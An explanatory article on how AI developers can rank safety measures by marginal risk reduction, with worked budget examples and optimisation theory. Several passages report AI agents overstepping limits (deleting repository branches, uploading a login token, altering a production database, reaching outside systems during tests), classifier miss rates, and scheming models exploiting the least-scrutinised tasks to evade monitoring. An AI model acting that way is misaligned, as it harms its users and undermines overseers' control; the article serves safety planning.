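# Ordering AI safety measures by marginal risk reduction when developers cannot adopt them all at once

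## Why must a developer choose among safety measures, and what does a ranking compare?

AI developers are companies that train and release large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models can cause harm if a user draws on one to commit fraud or plan an attack, if a thief copies one, or if one acts against its developer's instructions. A safety measure, often called a "mitigation" or "safeguard", is anything a developer does to make such harm less likely or less severe. No developer adopts every measure that has been proposed, so each has to choose which to adopt and in what order. Ordering measures by marginal risk reduction means estimating how much harm each would remove, given the measures already in place, and starting with the one that removes the most for the effort.

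Consider a developer with a new model and forty engineers who can work on safety. Its list has nine measures:

- Training for safe behaviour adjusts the model itself, usually by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, so that it refuses dangerous requests.
- Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs that scan what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material.
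- Access limits restrict who can use the model or its riskier functions, for example through identity checks or a release in stages.
- Protection of model weights guards the files of numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Monitoring means tracking how people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) behave after release, so that staff can step in.
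- In pre-release testing, staff look for dangerous abilities and for holes in the safeguards before customers get the model.
- In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer check its tests, its security and its claims.
- Incident reporting passes news of accidents and near misses to other developers or to a government, so that they can avoid the same failure.
- Delay postpones training or release until other measures are ready.

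If each measure would occupy ten engineers for half a year, the developer can start four of the nine. A real list would be far longer. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents, including government guidance, a California bill and research papers. That number probably overstates how many distinct measures there are, since documents that recommend similar things in different words each add entries, and 127 of the entries concern testing and auditing. Many of the 831 also came with no statement of which risk they were meant to reduce, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to rank them.

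### What limits adoption

Money is often not what limits a developer most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) cites figures from the filing of about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments and only about 5,300 employees. The company has still had to put one safety project ahead of another. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated safety goals. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from May 15 to September 30 because it had decided to spend the relevant resources on a different safety goal.

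The labour that a measure needs can also fall. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system for red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own safeguards to find their weak points. The company compared the system with earlier bounties, which paid outside testers for breaking its filters against biological-weapons requests. By its own account, the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks to months. A measure that needs too much labour now may need much less within months, so developers should update its rank as that changes.

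Computing power is scarcer. Filters, monitoring and most safety research run on chips. Anthropic described itself in its IPO filing as working in a "compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it could serve, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A chip that runs safety research is unavailable for serving customers or training the next model, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of an AI lab around that conflict. Gan assumes that the lab starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research on stronger models, 45 percent in serving customers and 5 percent in safety research. There is one published figure for a real company. Anthropic put about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research into safety work in a sample week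 in July, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That percentage excludes the computing power used to serve customers, which Gan's shares include. Anthropic said the figure was conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

Safety measures can also make a product less useful and reduce its revenue. A filter strict enough to stop most dangerous requests will block some harmless ones and may slow every reply. Access limits turn away customers, including ones who pay well. The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. Faster enforcement would have cost the company some of that money.

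Safety measures can also delay new models. NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* (2026) that Anthropic put off the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against the theft of weights. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A month's delay matters because more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak noted in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026). A developer therefore has to consider delay both as a safety measure in itself and as a drawback of other measures.

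Finally, the people in charge have to be willing to make sacrifices for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outpaced safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) cited an executive who saw no sense in binding one company while its competitors raced ahead. This willingness is hard for outsiders to measure. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, but he also thinks the company was playing down to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. The month's delay over weight security shows that it will sacrifice something. A developer's safety budget is the total money, staff, delay and lost usefulness it will accept for the sake of safety.

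### Expected harm, baseline and residual risk

The developer needs a quantity to rank measures by. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards express risk as some combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The simplest such combination is expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding up the results.

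Suppose that the developer with forty engineers worries about two outcomes in the coming year. Someone might misuse the public model to carry out a serious attack. The developer puts the chance of this at 1 percent and the severity at 10,000 units of harm, which makes an expected harm of 100 units. Or someone might steal the weights, with a chance of 2 percent and a severity of 3,000 units, which makes 60. Together that is 160 units. (What a unit of harm should be is a hard question. Here it only has to be the same for both outcomes.)

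A baseline is the starting point for measuring a change in risk. Here it is the developer's current situation, with one output filter already running and an expected harm of 160 units. If better protection of the model's weights halved the chance of theft, expected harm would fall to 130 units. This 30-unit drop is the measure's marginal risk reduction, and the remaining 130 units are the residual risk.

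A claim about how much a measure reduces risk is nearly useless without the baseline risk. In one of the policies that Gan tests, customers give up computing power to safety research, most of it early in a period of fast AI progress. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent in a dangerous world, and from 25 percent to 14 percent in a safer one. The proportional reduction is larger in the safer world (44 percent against 32), but the absolute reduction is more than twice as large in the dangerous one (24 percentage points against 11). Gan presents these figures as a scenario that rests on judgements about risk, not as a forecast. But the same arithmetic applies to any measure, and a ranking by expected harm uses the reduction in percentage points.

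A developer can use a ranking to choose which safety measure to add next, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a training method could reduce scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer may accept the remaining risk. If it finds the risk too high, the standard procedure, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is to add another measure, assess the risk again, and hold back the release until the level is acceptable. A figure like "under 1 percent" is also not a measure of expected harm, since it leaves out what a scheming model would go on to do.

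### Ranking risks and ranking measures

People use "priority" for three different lists. One orders risks by size. Another orders safety measures by the harm each would remove if it were the only safeguard. The third, a ranking by marginal risk reduction, orders measures by the harm each would remove on top of the safeguards the developer already has.

The three lists can disagree even in the small case above. Say the developer has ten engineers left and can use them either to protect the weights or to build a second filter, this one for inputs. With no safeguards, the chance of a serious attack would be 4 percent, and the second filter alone would lower it to 1.2 percent. But the filter already running has lowered it to 1 percent. Because the two filters would mostly catch the same requests, adding the second would only lower the chance to 0.9 percent.

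| Candidate measure | Risk it addresses | Expected harm from that risk today | Harm removed as the only safeguard | Harm removed if added today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second filter | Misuse of the public model | 100 | 280 | 10 |
| Better protection of weights | Theft of the weights | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Misuse is the larger risk, and the filter is by far the stronger measure on its own. The ten engineers should still work on securing the model weights, because they would remove three times as much harm there as they would by working on the filter.

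The size of a risk still matters because it limits how much a measure can remove. A measure aimed only at theft can remove at most 60 units. The engineers may still be right to work on misuse if the developer can find a measure that reduces it in a different way. Identity checks that halved the remaining chance of an attack would remove 50 units and rank first.

Experts' rankings also shift when the question changes. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants scored possible areas of work by their importance for AI security. Seven more experts judged how hard each area would be, and the researchers checked how much work was already under way, which gave a second score for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, while a free online library of security guidance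 ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two areas, sharing information about incidents and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, were in the top ten on both scores. Tamper-proof hardware for model weights ranked eighth for importance but was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

These lists cover the whole field, including governments, so no single company can adopt them as its plan. They are also based on ratings, not on measured harm. The paper discloses a conflict of interest. Several of its authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, and standards for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research institute that employs some of the other authors, had independent reviewers look for bias.

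Another survey gives some support for starting with the biggest risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5, once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical, cost-effective safety efforts. Ratings for every risk were lower with the safety efforts, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and the reductions tended to be larger for risks that were rated higher to begin with. Bigger risks may be easier to reduce, or, as the study points out, high ratings may only have more room to fall. The ratings also concern everything that organisations and governments might do together, so they don't show a developer how much ten more engineers would add.

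An older shortcut in safety engineering is to rank measures by kind. Engineers first try to design the danger out of the product, then put guards around what is left, and rely on warnings and instructions last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For AI, the closest equivalent to designing the danger out is removing dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues find the evidence for this uneven. It seems able to keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as abusive language. So a developer cannot assume that the measure engineers would rank first will reduce risk the most.

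Developers are left to estimate each measure's effect case by case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes splitting a cyberattack into steps, finding the step that holds attackers back, and putting scarce defences there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the same reasoning to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The paper argues that heavy spending on this research could leave systems less safe if it takes money from safeguards that would work sooner. It recommends that investors first estimate how much safety the research would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

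Marginal risk reduction compares the risk from one developer with and without a measure. It differs from "marginal risk", which in company safety policies usually means competitor-relative risk, the risk that a model adds to a world that already contains competitors' models. If a rival's model would help an attacker just as much, the competitor-relative risk of misuse is close to zero, because the attacker could use that model instead. But a rival's existence does not reduce other risks. NDTV reported that four of Anthropic's models got into real outside computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. A check that kept such tests offline would have prevented this regardless of what competitors sold.

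## How is a ranking by marginal risk reduction calculated?

Let R(S) be the expected harm that remains when a developer has a set S of safety measures in place. For one more measure, m, the formula is:

marginal reduction of m = R(S) − R(S with m)

The result depends on S as well as on m, which is why a second filter was worth so little to a developer that already ran one. A developer with a fixed safety budget can turn the formula into a ranking in four steps:

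1. Estimate the marginal reduction of every measure it has not yet adopted, given those it has.
2. Divide each reduction by the measure's cost.
3. Adopt the measure with the highest ratio among those that still fit in the budget.
4. Recalculate the reductions and repeat until nothing else fits.

Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm, because it takes the best option at each step and never reverses a choice.

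Many organisations leave out the division by cost and work on their biggest risks first. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) used simulations to test formulas that ignore cost, such as probability times impact, which many commercial risk-management programs use to set priorities. These formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60 percent of the best possible risk reduction for the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 percent, except with the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks. Cox did not need to recalculate the ranking because the measures in his simulations did not affect one another. AI safety measures often overlap, and when they do, the recalculation in the fourth step matters too.

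### An example with four measures

A hypothetical developer estimates a 10 percent chance that its systems will cause a catastrophe. Of the 10 percentage points, 4 come from misuse of its public model, 3 from theft of the model's weights, and 3 from misaligned internal agents, which are AI agents that do the developer's own work but pursue aims it did not intend. The example treats all three catastrophes as equally bad, so percentage points can serve as units of harm. The developer has 6 units of budget and four candidate measures.

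| Measure | Effect | Cost | Points removed with nothing else in place | Points per unit of cost | Points per unit of cost after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User screening | Cuts misuse by 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | (adopted) |
| Filters | Cut misuse by 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Review of agents' actions | Cuts risk from internal agents by 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight security | Cuts theft by 60% | 6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 (no longer fits) |

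If the developer ranks the measures only once, assessing each as if no other were in place, it chooses screening and then filters, which use up the budget. Their separate reductions add up to 4.4 points, more than the entire risk of misuse. But screening halves that risk to 2 points, and filters then remove 60 percent of the remainder, or 1.2 points, so together they remove only 3.2 points. They would remove less if people who get past the screening were better than others at getting past the filters.

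If the developer recalculates after adopting screening, filters drop to 0.3 points per unit of cost and review of agents' actions comes next, at 0.5. Together, screening and review remove 3.5 points and cost 5 units instead of 6. No other combination within the budget removes more. A developer that ignored cost and always took the largest reduction would choose filters, then screening, and again remove 3.2 points.

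Each recalculated ratio may need another round of expert judgement. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, describe a shortcut that works when adopting one measure never makes another more valuable. A measure's new ratio then cannot exceed its old one. After adopting screening, the developer first re-estimates filters, which had the next-highest ratio, and finds that their ratio has fallen to 0.3. It then re-estimates review, which is still at 0.5. Weight security was never above 0.3, so the developer can choose review without re-estimating weight security.

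The table also shows how two careful analysts could give the same measure different ratios. Filters score 0.6 against a baseline of no safeguards and 0.3 against a baseline that includes screening. Špačková and Straub (2015), in *Cost-benefit analysis for optimization of risk protection under budget constraints*, describe this problem in protection against floods and other natural hazards. Some analysts compare a measure with the current level of protection and others compare it with doing nothing, so their benefit-cost ratios are not safely comparable.

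Špačková and Straub recommend looking at how much risk each extra unit of spending removes. They show that separate teams can use this figure to share one budget without planning together, provided that no team's measures change another team's risk. Management sets one threshold for all the teams. If the threshold in the example were 0.4 points of risk reduction per unit of cost, the misuse team would adopt screening and stop, the agent team would adopt review, and the security team would adopt nothing, which gives the same package as before.

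### Measures that no longer fit

Theft is now the largest remaining risk, at 3 of 6.5 points, and the developer has done nothing about it. Weight security would take the whole budget, so the developer can't adopt it after using any of the budget on another measure. Ruling it out does no harm here, because screening and review remove more risk than weight security would, but with other numbers it can be a serious mistake.

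Suppose a developer with the same budget of 6 has only two candidate measures. The small one costs 1 and removes 0.5 points, and the large one costs 6 and removes 2.4. The small measure removes more risk per unit of cost, 0.5 points against 0.4, so the developer adopts it first. That leaves 5 units, which is too little for the large measure. The developer removes only 0.5 points, but could have removed 2.4 by adopting the large measure instead.

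The loss can be arbitrarily close to total. If the small measure cost 0.1 and removed 0.05 points, its ratio would still be 0.5, and the developer would achieve only about 2 percent of the possible risk reduction. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) notes that selecting by ratio alone therefore guarantees no minimum performance.

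The usual fix is for the developer to complete the four steps, compare the resulting package with the best single measure that fits within the full budget, and adopt whichever removes more risk. With the two candidates, it would drop the small measure and adopt the large one.

This prevents the worst failures, but it doesn't always find the best package. If the developer in the four-measure example has a budget of 7, it still starts with screening and then adds review, which together remove 3.5 points. Filters and review would use the whole budget and remove 3.9. The repair doesn't change the result, because the best single measure removes only 2.4.

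If the list is short, the developer can avoid the problem by checking every combination of measures. Four measures have 16 combinations and nine have 512, which a computer can check almost instantly given a formula for R(S). Forty measures have about a trillion, which makes a step-by-step method hard to avoid.

### Diminishing returns and what they guarantee

How much can a developer lose by choosing one measure at a time? Mathematicians have an answer for measures with diminishing returns, a property they call submodularity. It means that a measure never removes more harm when added to a larger set than when added to a smaller set contained in it. In symbols, if T includes every measure in S and perhaps others, then

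R(S) − R(S with m) ≥ R(T) − R(T with m)

Dutta and colleagues illustrate this with sensors that each cover a disc of floor. A new sensor adds less coverage the more its disc overlaps the others. Filters and screening behave the same way, because both stop some of the same misuse.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for a fixed number of choices with diminishing returns, step-by-step selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible total. That is about 63 percent. (The number e is the mathematical constant 2.718...)

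The proof can be illustrated with the developer that has forty engineers and can start four of nine measures, each needing ten engineers. Suppose the best four would together remove 100 units of harm. The developer starts with a gap of 100 units, and at least one of those four measures must be able to close a quarter of it alone. The developer picks whichever measure removes the most harm, so its first choice also closes at least a quarter. Because returns diminish, the same reasoning applies to the gap that remains after each choice. The gap is therefore at most 75 units after one choice, then about 56, 42 and 32, so the four choices remove at least 68 of the 100 units. With more choices, the guaranteed share falls, but never below 63 percent.

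*Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) showed that no method can guarantee a better result with similarly little computation.

A developer may not meet the theorem's conditions. Every measure has to cost the same. No measure may increase expected harm, as a monitoring system could if it gave attackers a new way into the developer's computers. Returns have to diminish, which they don't when measures work only together, such as an alarm and the staff who respond to it. The developer also has to know the reductions, since bad estimates may lead it to choose the wrong measures. The 63 percent is a share of what the best package would remove. If the best four measures would remove only 1 of 10 percentage points of risk, the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 0.6 points.

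The guarantee improves when measures overlap less. Dutta and colleagues explain this with curvature, the largest share of its stand-alone value that any measure loses when all the others are in place. In the four-measure example, screening loses the most, 60 percent, because it removes 2 points by itself but only 0.8 once filters are running. If the four measures cost the same, a curvature of 60 percent would raise the guaranteed minimum from 63 to about 75 percent. With no overlap, the minimum would be 100 percent.

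The guarantee is weaker when measures have different costs, as real ones do. In *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) calculated that selecting measures by ratio, then comparing the result with the best single measure, always achieves at least 42.9 percent of the best possible reduction. Part of their proof relies on computer calculations, which they repeated with separately written programs. Some caution is reasonable because, according to *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), two earlier works claimed a guarantee of about 39 percent with flawed proofs, though researchers later found a correct proof.

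The worst case that Baliga and colleagues describe could arise in a company with two large projects that would each take about 46 percent of the budget. Before starting either, the company funds a long series of small fixes that each address a small part of the same risks. Each fix offers the most risk reduction for its cost when it is chosen. Together, the fixes make the large projects somewhat less valuable and leave too little money for either one.

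A developer can guard against this by splitting large projects into stages that are useful separately, because the guaranteed minimum rises to 59 percent if no measure takes more than a tenth of the budget. It also helps to skip a measure that doesn't fit and continue down the list, since stopping there lowers the guarantee to about 36 percent. *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019) proved that a developer is guaranteed half of the optimum if, at every stage, it tries adding the best single measure that still fits and then keeps the best package found. Repeating the selection from every starting set of up to three measures that fits the budget brings the guarantee back to 63 percent, according to Dutta and colleagues. That would also solve the example with a budget of 7, since filters and review are one of the starting sets.

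Baliga and colleagues prove their 42.9 percent result for a single budget. Developers usually have several, because engineers, computing power and tolerable delay can each run out. One practical approach is to divide each measure's marginal risk reduction by the amount it uses of the scarcest resource and reject any package that exceeds the other limits, but the 42.9 percent result then no longer applies.

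These percentages apply to the list of measures on which the method does worst. It probably does much better on ordinary lists, as Cox's 98 to 100 percent suggests. In the four-measure example, the method found the best package with a budget of 6 and achieved 90 percent of the optimum with a budget of 7. Errors in the estimates are likely to lose a developer more risk reduction than the method itself does. If review reduced the risk from agents by 25 percent instead of 50, screening and filters would be the better package.

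### Using costly measures only on the riskiest tasks

A developer can apply many measures in part, for example by reviewing only some of its agents' actions. To rank such a measure, the developer divides it into parts and treats each part as a separate candidate.

Suppose that the riskiest 10 percent of agents' actions account for 80 percent of the risk from agents. Reviewing only those would cost 0.3 units instead of 3 and still remove 1.2 of the 1.5 points, or 4 points per unit of cost, far above anything else on the list. Reviewing the other 90 percent would cost 2.7 units and remove 0.3 points, which puts it at the bottom. With a budget of 6.3, the developer could fund the partial review, screening and filters, and would remove 4.4 points. If it had to review all actions or none, it could remove at most 3.5 points with the same budget.

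Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, applies this reasoning to very expensive safeguards. If a safeguard makes an action 100 times as expensive but is used on only 0.1 percent of actions, total costs rise by about 10 percent. The extra money could pay for closer checks while the model works, or for a separate, much more heavily vetted model. Gooen argues that the common worry about losing customers to cheaper rivals assumes a company pays for heavy safeguards on every action. Gooen thinks that less than 1 percent of tasks carry catastrophic risk, and that protecting these could bring most of the available safety benefit.

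He argues this but does not measure how risk is spread across tasks. The cost also depends heavily on the share of actions involved. Applied to 1 percent of actions, the same safeguard would roughly double total costs.

Gooen suggests two ways to separate the risky tasks from the rest. Developers could learn to recognise them, starting with obvious cases such as work on frontier models or on a major company's database. Or they could organise the work so that only a few agents can do anything dangerous, much as companies let only a few employees use the bank account. He accepts that neither would help much if risk were spread widely over ordinary tasks.

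Recognising risky tasks requires a definition of risk. When a reader asked Gooen, "Top n% of what?", he replied with examples, such as a production database (one that a live service depends on) and, above all, a nuclear weapons programme's production database. Examples like these don't settle the cases in between. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had the same difficulty when it built a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block an agent's action. In repeated tests, the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked the same action, and Cursor found that this was usually because its instructions were too vague.

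Anthropic has tried recognizing dangerous actions on a large scale in its coding agent, Claude Code. In "auto mode", a classifier checks each step, such as running a command, before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the extra computation per step as small, so checking every action to find the few dangerous ones seems practical.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. gu-log (2026) reported Anthropic's results for a first check alone and for the full system, which adds a second. On 10,000 real actions, adding the second check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, but the share missed also rose in a test with 1,000 artificial examples of data theft, from 1.8 to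 5.7 percent.

Suppose a developer used this classifier to decide which actions get Gooen's safeguard at 100 times the normal cost. A false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would alone add about 40 percent to total costs, four times what Gooen budgeted for the whole scheme. With only the first check, total costs would rise to more than nine times their original level. A safeguard at 10 times the normal cost looks far more realistic, since the same 0.4 percent rate would add less than 4 percent. Anthropic built the classifier to block actions, so one designed to choose which actions get a safeguard might do better. But the better a developer can identify the actions that need a safeguard, the more it can afford to spend on each one.

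Whether the developer sorts whole tasks or single actions also matters. Anthropic keeps a log of harmful things its agents have done during ordinary engineering work. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. A developer using Gooen's examples would have flagged the database in advance. But tidying a code repository would probably have looked harmless until the agent started deleting branches, so a developer that sorted only by task would have missed the risk.

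Another reason to concentrate human review on fewer actions is that reviewers may catch less as requests accumulate. Hyrax reported a test in which people had to approve or reject an agent's commands. They stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, while the classifier stopped 89 percent. The reviewers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Reviewing every action may therefore remove less risk than reviewing a few well-chosen ones, even before counting the extra time it takes.

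All of this evidence concerns agents that were careless or too eager. A scheming model would be a harder test because it would have a reason to do its damage in the tasks that got the least scrutiny, and risk would move to the places the developer had judged safe. Limiting access should then hold up better than recognition, because an agent that cannot reach the model weights cannot steal them, however harmless its task looks.

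## What changes when measures depend on each other or take time?

The step-by-step method works best when every measure has some effect by itself, and it treats all measures as if they took effect immediately. Often, though, a measure is useless until another is in place, fails in the same circumstances as the measures meant to back it up, or takes a year or more to build.

### Measures that work only together

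Suppose a developer with a budget of 4 units wants to catch AI agents that damage its internal systems. It could keep detailed logs of their actions, at a cost of 1 unit, and hire reviewers to read the logs, at a cost of 3. Neither measure reduces risk without the other, but together they would remove 2 percentage points of risk. The developer could instead spend its whole budget on an extra filter that removes 1 point.

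If the developer assesses one measure at a time, logs and reviewers each score zero, so it chooses the filter. Recalculating doesn't help, because logs and reviewers each stay at zero until the developer has adopted the other. The developer removes 1 point of risk when it could have removed 2 by adopting logs and reviewers together.

The remedy is to list the pair as a single candidate. Together, logs and reviewers remove 0.5 points per unit of cost, twice as much as the filter. Each should also stay on the list separately, since a developer may already have one of them. A developer that already keeps logs for fixing bugs would get the full 2 points by paying only for the reviewers, which works out to 0.67 points per unit of cost.

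Bundles also prevent double counting. The developer would lose 2 points of risk reduction if it dropped either its logs or its reviewers. Crediting each team with the loss its measure prevents would give a total of 4 points, although the two teams together remove only 2.

A milder form of the problem arises when each measure works alone but works better alongside the others. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2013), in *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, give an example from climate policy, where promoting electric cars and clean electricity together cuts emissions more than the two policies would separately. The step-by-step method can find such measures, but it will rank the first of them too low.

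Forty measures form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, which is far too many for experts to assess. A more practical way to find the bundles is to take one pathway to harm and ask what has to happen for someone to interrupt it. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, which describes a method for measuring cybersecurity risk, compares ordinary lists of security controls to anatomy because the lists name the parts without explaining how they work together. The institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM) Standard V1.0* (2025) divides the detection of an attack into visibility, monitoring and recognition. In the example, logs would provide the visibility, and the reviewers would have to do the monitoring and recognition. Somebody also needs the authority to stop an agent, or detection won't prevent the damage.

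However, a bundle can be effective even if one of its parts is useless. Before adopting a bundle, the developer should remove each part in turn and check that the bundle's effect falls by enough to justify that part's cost.

### Measures that fail together

Developers often use several measures against one risk so that if one fails, another may still work. This helps less if the measures fail for the same reasons.

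Suppose two layers of defence each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. Now suppose 30 percent of each layer's failures have a common cause, perhaps because the developer trained two filters on the same examples. The common cause lets 3 percent of attacks through both layers. Each layer also misses 7 percent for reasons of its own, and these failures coincide about 0.5 percent of the time. The total is about 3.5 percent:

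0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

A developer that assumed independence would underestimate the number of attacks that get through by more than a factor of three. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would only lower the share that gets through to 3.03 percent, and no number of such layers could bring it below 3 percent. The developer would do better to eliminate two thirds of the common cause, since two layers would then let through only 1.5 percent.

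A second layer that misses more attacks could also be the better choice if it fails independently of the first. If it misses 20 percent of attacks, 2 percent would get past both layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar argument about alignment methods, which are ways of training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm. They think researchers should often prefer a method that fails more often to one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods. In their example, ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, and 10 percent of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

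Dung and Mai then examined seven alignment methods and judged whether each might fail under seven conditions. Four of the methods show the pattern:

- In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer.
- In training on AI feedback, another AI system does the comparing, guided by written rules.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
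- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a high cost for safety | holds | holds | unclear | holds |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds |
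| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail |
| AI systems collude with each other | holds | may fail | may fail | holds |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in general | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

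In this table, a developer that already trains on human feedback would gain no protection from adding AI feedback, which may fail in all the same conditions and one more. Debate would cover one of the gaps, and representation engineering would cover three. If the developer used all three methods, only the last condition could make all of them fail. Dung and Mai call debate and representation engineering a promising pair for this reason, though nobody yet knows how well debate would fit into companies' training methods.

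The last condition applies to all seven methods except "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it.

The table is a weak basis for ranking real measures. It records the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and it sometimes conflicts with their own text. For example, they mark iterated amplification, a method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so counting entries gives a remote danger the same weight as a probable one. Developers can best use it as a reminder to ask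 what would make a new layer of defence fail, and whether the existing layers would still hold if it did.

### Plans that survive a false assumption

Whole safety plans can have the same weakness as a stack of similar filters. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Dickens, 2026) lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depended on. Among them are that AI abilities will improve without unexpectedly large jumps, that tests will reveal dangerous abilities, and that Google will devote enough computing power to alignment research even when other uses would be more profitable. Dickens argues that the plan fails if any one condition is false. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 43 percent chance that all eight were true.

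He proposes that developers combine measures that depend on different conditions. One measure might need condition A, a second only B, and a third only C. The plan can still work if any two of the conditions turn out to be false. Even if each condition had only an independent 50 percent chance of being true, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one was true.

Both calculations assume that the conditions are independent. If the conditions tend to be true or false together, the chance of success is higher than 43 percent for a plan that needs all eight and lower than 87.5 percent for a plan that needs only one of three. A broad plan therefore has an advantage only if its assumptions don't tend to fail together.

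Dickens is also describing an old plan. He drafted most of the essay in 2025 and writes that he is not sure what companies' plans look like now. He acknowledges that Google's plan had some breadth, because it aimed both to stop models from pursuing bad goals and to limit the harm if they did. Breadth also has a drawback, since a developer that splits a small safety budget among three measures may leave all three too weak to work.

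A ranking by marginal risk reduction can account for assumptions that measures share. Suppose a developer's main measure removes all of a 10-point risk if assumption A is true and none of it otherwise. If A has a 70 percent chance of being true, the expected remaining risk is 3 points, all from the case where A is false. A second measure that also needs A would remove none of those 3 points, however good it is, while a measure with a 50 percent chance of working, for reasons unrelated to A, would remove an expected 1.5.

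### Which measure should a team build first?

If one team builds several measures in sequence, each risk keeps causing harm until the team finishes the measure against it, so the order matters even if the team will eventually build everything. W. E. Smith published the rule for this problem in 1956. The team divides the harm each measure will prevent per month by the number of months needed to build it, then builds the measures in order from the highest result to the lowest.

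Suppose that one measure takes a month to build and removes 0.1 points of harm a month, while another takes twelve months and removes 0.6. Smith's ratio is 0.1 for the short measure and 0.05 for the long one, so the short one should come first. The harm that accumulates before both are finished confirms this:

- Short first: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 13 = 7.9 points
- Long first: 0.6 × 12 + 0.1 × 13 = 8.5 points

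Building the short measure first prevents more harm, even though that measure removes only a sixth as much harm per month as the long one. This order delays the long measure by one month, which allows 0.6 points of harm, whereas building the long measure first delays the short one by twelve months, which allows 1.2 points.

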